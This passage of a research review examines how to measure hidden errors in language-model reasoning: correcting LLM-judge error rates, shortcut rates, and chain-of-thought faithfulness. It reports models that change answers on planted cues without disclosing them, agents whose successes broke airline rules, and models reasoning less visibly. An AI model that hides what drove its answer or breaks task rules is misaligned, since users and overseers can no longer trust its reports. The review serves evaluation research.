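Partial credit can also be right on average but wrong in most cases. Gull and colleagues give half a point when only some of the requested values in an answer are right. Two experts reread each of 18 such answers. They called the answer fully correct in 18 of the 36 readings and incorrect in 9, so half a point was right in at most a quarter of the readings. The models still ranked in the same order when credit was given in proportion to the number of right values.

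None of these softer scores gives a hidden-error share, because they don't set a cutoff for which outputs count as flawed. A pass/fail check for serious failures sets that cutoff, and testers can report minor failures separately.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Most of the published rates depend on a model judge, which makes two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the fraction of truly flawed outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of sound outputs that it flags by mistake. Flags come from both groups, so

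flagged share = sensitivity × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

If a judge catches 80% of the outputs with flawed reasoning, wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and flags 24% of outputs overall, the true share with flawed reasoning is (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%.

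Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and estimates the two error rates from outputs that people have labeled. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes the judge does better than random guessing. The judges in Taşaltı and colleagues' test don't meet this condition, because they flagged altered solutions about as often as the originals. The formula's denominator is therefore about zero, and no correction is possible.

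A weak judge can also make a system look more reliable than it is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions. The judge recognized only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one case it flagged nothing. The formula can't recover the true share from a result of zero, because a judge that misses nearly every failure would also report zero.

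Reading every flagged output by hand removes false alarms but doesn't find errors that were never flagged. Cao and colleagues did this for their airline runs and found that about 25% of GPT-5's successes broke a rule. If their judge caught 60% of such runs, the true share would be 0.25 / 0.60, or about 42%. They didn't measure the judge's sensitivity, so the size of this correction is unknown.

### Are the shortcut rates lower bounds?

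Ren and colleagues measured both error rates for their panel of model judges. On solutions their experts had labeled, the panel caught 63 of 103 shortcuts (a sensitivity of 61%) and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 sound solutions (a false-alarm rate of 17%). Because misses outnumbered false alarms by 40 to 32, they conclude that all their published rates are lower bounds.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the balance between misses and false alarms depends on how common shortcuts are. In a batch of 100 solutions with 10 shortcuts, the same panel would miss about 4 shortcuts and wrongly flag about 15 sound solutions. It would report 21% when the truth was 10%. Setting the flagged share equal to the true share gives the point at which the two kinds of mistake cancel:

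true share = false-alarm rate / (1 − sensitivity + false-alarm rate) = 0.168 / 0.557 ≈ 30%

The panel undercounts shortcuts when more than 30% of solutions contain them and overcounts when fewer do. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the labeled solutions, so the panel undercounted there.

For ten of the eleven models, the panel flagged less than 30% of right answers. The table shows some of these rates after the correction, which assumes that the panel's error rates are the same for every model and for right and wrong answers.

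| Model | Flagged, all solutions | Corrected | Flagged, right answers | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.4% | 98% | 44.1% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.2% | 48% | 23.7% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 43% | 19.0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22.0% | 12% | 21.0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.1% | −6% | 8.2% | −19% |

On these assumptions, GPT-5.5's measured 21% is more than double the true figure. But the corrected values are imprecise. Because the sample contains 190 sound solutions, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be from 12% to 23%. That uncertainty alone puts GPT-5.5's corrected share between zero and about 18%.

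The negative values for Gemini are impossible, so at least one assumption must be wrong. The false-alarm rate isn't constant, as the results on easy problems show. If the panel flagged 17% of sound solutions everywhere, it would have flagged at least 17% of the solutions to easy problems. It flagged 2.2%, so its false-alarm rate on those problems can't be much above 2%. The rate may also be lower for Gemini, which benefits from the stricter vote for panel members.

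The labeled sample also distorts both error rates. An earlier, single judge had flagged 107 of its 300 solutions, so the sample contained too many sound solutions that look suspicious and too many shortcuts that are easy to spot.

The published figures allow a rough correction for the single judge. In the sample, its sensitivity was 63% and its false-alarm rate was 21%, so it would overcount whenever the true share was below 36%. In the full set of hard problems, it flagged about 22% of solutions by the three labeled models. Weighting the sample to match that rate gives a sensitivity of 46% and a false-alarm rate of 12%, so the judge would overcount only if the true share was below 18%. The panel's 30% is probably too high for the same reason.

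Ren and colleagues make a similar correction for these three models, which raises the estimated share of shortcuts from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. The chemistry estimate is the least reliable, because the judge's agreement with the experts there was hardly better than chance. Still, the correction is good evidence that the single judge undercounted shortcuts on hard problems. It doesn't show that every published figure is a lower bound, because the experts labeled no solutions by the other eight models and nobody reported the judges' error rates on right answers alone.

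### Error rates that change from model to model

Using one set of judge error rates for several models can reverse a comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. He measured a judge's quality as its sensitivity minus its false-alarm rate, which is the denominator in the formula that corrects for the judge's errors. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the corrected estimate put the wrong model ahead with high confidence.

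Dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch. In Fiedler's simulations, when the judge's quality was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, correcting the comparison moved it further from the truth. Ren and colleagues' panel has a quality of 0.44 on the labeled sample, low enough for modest differences between models to matter.

The correction works better with a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to decide whether two comments on the same scientific paper were similar. The judge correctly matched 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 others, which gives it a quality of 0.84. But none of the labeled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the study had to assume that the judge's error rates were the same for such pairs.

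### Checks against known intermediate values

Engineering problems allow a stricter test of the judges because a program can calculate every intermediate quantity. Gull and colleagues wrote their templates as code that produces the question, the answer and a complete worked solution. Three experts in each branch of engineering approved every template in that branch. To test the evaluation itself, three experts labeled every step of 300 solutions written by five models outside the main comparison, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

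A model judge reviewed the steps that had passed the arithmetic program. Across all solutions, 64% of the steps it flagged were real errors. In solutions with right answers, only 7 of 15 were (47%). That sample is tiny, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. But a lower figure is expected where errors are rare. With Ren and colleagues' error rates, 61% of flags would be correct if 30% of solutions were flawed, but only 16% would be if 5% were flawed.

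The arithmetic program and the judge together also missed 64% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in right answers. A low share of flagged answers on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean that few right answers contain errors.

Of the 178 wrong steps the experts found inside right answers, 175 were minor calculation errors, such as writing 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 when the result is 0.95263. If the experts had found only the other three, the models would have looked almost free of hidden errors.

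Gull and colleagues tested whether the checks could catch a more serious fault by misstating a rule or formula in each of 60 sound solutions without changing any numbers. The automatic checks caught none, and four model judges flagged at most about a third as errors. The test is hard because the calculations still follow the correct rule. But this sort of error matters most to a student who copies the method, and a score based on numbers can't detect it.

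### Valid routes and disagreements between experts

A process score can also mark sound work as wrong if it expects a particular route. EngTrace measures the fraction of intermediate values in its worked solution that also appear in the model's solution. One correct solution scored one third because its route, though valid, skipped two of the three values. When experts reviewed values that the judge had ruled missing, they said in a third of their readings that the model's route didn't need them. Gull and colleagues therefore treat the measure as showing how closely a model follows the reference route, not how soundly it reasons.

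The engineering experts agreed more about final answers than about individual steps, scoring 0.97 and 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they relabeled some solutions without seeing their earlier labels, each expert's new labels agreed with the old ones at only 0.83. Some of the disagreement over steps therefore arises because individual experts are inconsistent, which a better definition of an error may not fix.

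Labeling mistakes also distort estimates of a judge's error rates. Suppose that 30% of solutions are flawed and that experts mislabel 5% of the flawed solutions and 5% of the sound ones. A perfect judge would then appear to miss 11% of the flawed solutions, because 11% of the solutions labeled as flawed would be sound. Ren and colleagues had only one expert label each solution, so it is unknown how much of the panel's 39% miss rate comes from expert mistakes.

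Some mistakes clearly came from the judges. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The single judge accepted the claim, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number is 23² × 1867. Other mistakes came from the questions. The experts found that about 3% of the sampled problems had a wrong reference answer or conditions that no answer could meet, and two of these problems led the judge to flag sound work.

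### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

Even a perfect grader of written reasoning would be grading only the text, which may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Researchers call the text faithful if it does. Neither validity nor faithfulness guarantees the other.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a cue to a question and checking whether the model mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked which culture, known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The correct answer is Mississippian. When they added that a Stanford professor thought it was Hohokam, a model sometimes switched to Hohokam. In some of these responses it wrote that it should respect the professor's choice, while in others it only asserted that the Hohokam were associated with the temple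 mounds.

When this cue changed the answer, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the corresponding non-reasoning model. These rates depended heavily on the cue. When the user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", hardly any model acknowledged that the reply was why it had changed its answer.

Newer models vary just as much. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open models with six kinds of hint, and the models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers it influenced. These rates also depend on how the answers are classified. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 answers and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%.

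Most of these tests push models toward wrong answers. An earlier study by Cornish and Rogers, summarized by Young, is more relevant to hidden errors because it also used helpful hints. On logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this holds more widely, models may be least likely to disclose outside help when it leads them to the right answer, and a grader looking for false steps would miss the omission.

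Mentioning the cue doesn't prove that the reasoning is faithful either. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) points out that a model can mention a user's preference once and then argue for it without stating a decision to follow it. The usual test would count that reasoning as faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the cue test is too strict in another way. A short text can't list everything that influenced an answer, so reasoning that leaves out the cue may only be incomplete. In responses that failed the cue test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. In those cases the model was using the reasoning text, even though the text didn't mention the cue.

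Their other main argument is weaker. When they sampled 16 responses to each question, one small model mentioned the professor at least once for nearly 90% of questions. But a model that mentions the cue in only 13% of its responses would mention it at least once for 89% of questions, given 16 independent attempts at each. A grader normally has just one response to read. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in formatting or metadata.

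Incomplete reasoning is nearly as much of a problem for measuring hidden errors as unfaithful reasoning, because the missing part may be the flawed one. The text can reveal little even when a model reverses its answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Apart from the final attribution, the reasoning was almost as similar as when the model gave the same answer twice, except for GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed with its answer.

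*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how many of a model's written steps affected its answer in 100 examples, with and without a cue suggesting an answer. In 37 of them, the model already gave the suggested answer without the cue. Adding the cue didn't change those answers, but far fewer of the written steps then affected them.

### Models trained on the wrong text

Experiments with small models show that intermediate text can be useful without being a valid argument. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of manatees in a salt marsh. A program can determine which quantities each step needs, so it can check the reasoning without a judge.

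For a model trained on correct solutions, right answers and valid reasoning nearly always went together on problems of familiar length. On the longest problems, which were much longer than those it had trained on, the model got 58% of the answers right, and 31.6% of those right answers had invalid reasoning. The chance that unsound reasoning still gets the right result, g, is therefore about 30%. Luck may explain about half of that, because always answering zero would be right about 15% of the time.

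The program can reject valid steps. In the paper's main example, the problem says that two quantities, Q and A, are equal, but a step that uses A where the reference uses Q would fail. Some of the 31.6% may therefore be valid alternatives. The program can also accept wrong steps, because it checks which quantities a step combines but not whether the step adds or multiplies them.

Puduppully and colleagues then trained models on solutions that belonged to different problems. These models never wrote valid reasoning, but they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. Most of that success came from short problems. The models solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only about 20% of those with fifteen. On longer problems, they did little better than always answering zero.

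Scrambling a small part of the training text did less damage. With 10% shuffling, no solution passed the program's checks, yet the model got 60% of the longest problems right, slightly more than the model trained on intact text. With 30% shuffling, it got 28% right. The text evidently didn't have to be a valid derivation to help the model, but arbitrary text would not have worked.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) found an even weaker link between valid intermediate steps and correct answers in mazes. They trained models on the record of a search algorithm's steps, followed by the route it found. Models trained with records from unrelated mazes did about as well as those trained with the right ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning then produced more correct routes without consistently making the models' own records more valid.

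The experiments show that a model can depend on its intermediate text and reach the right answer even when the text is invalid as an argument. This doesn't mean that the reasoning of large commercial models is meaningless, because the experiments used small models trained on text that researchers had deliberately corrupted. Puduppully and colleagues state that they did not measure faithfulness, and that an invalid text doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

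Graders may have no written reasoning to check for some problems. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models are solving more hard problems without visible reasoning. The measured share of correct answers with wrong reasoning could then fall simply because models write down fewer steps.

### What sub-questions and logged actions avoid

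Asking separate questions avoids part of this difficulty because each answer can be graded on its own. If a model calls an anemone fish an invertebrate, the answer is wrong however the model produced it, and the grader doesn't need to assume that the text describes a computation. Young also cites work by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, who found that having a model split a question into sub-questions before answering made its reasoning more faithful. With separate questions, the grader still can't tell whether one answer influenced another.

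Logged actions provide more evidence, because they show what an agent looked up. If the log contains no lookup of a customer's fare rules, the agent can't have read them during the task, even if it issued the correct refund. It may have guessed or remembered them. The log also directly records harmful actions, such as changing an account without verifying the customer's identity, which breaks the rule whatever reasons the agent wrote down.

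A log doesn't show whether the agent used what it looked up. Evaluators can test this by changing the fare rules in a copy of the task and checking whether the agent's decision changes with them.
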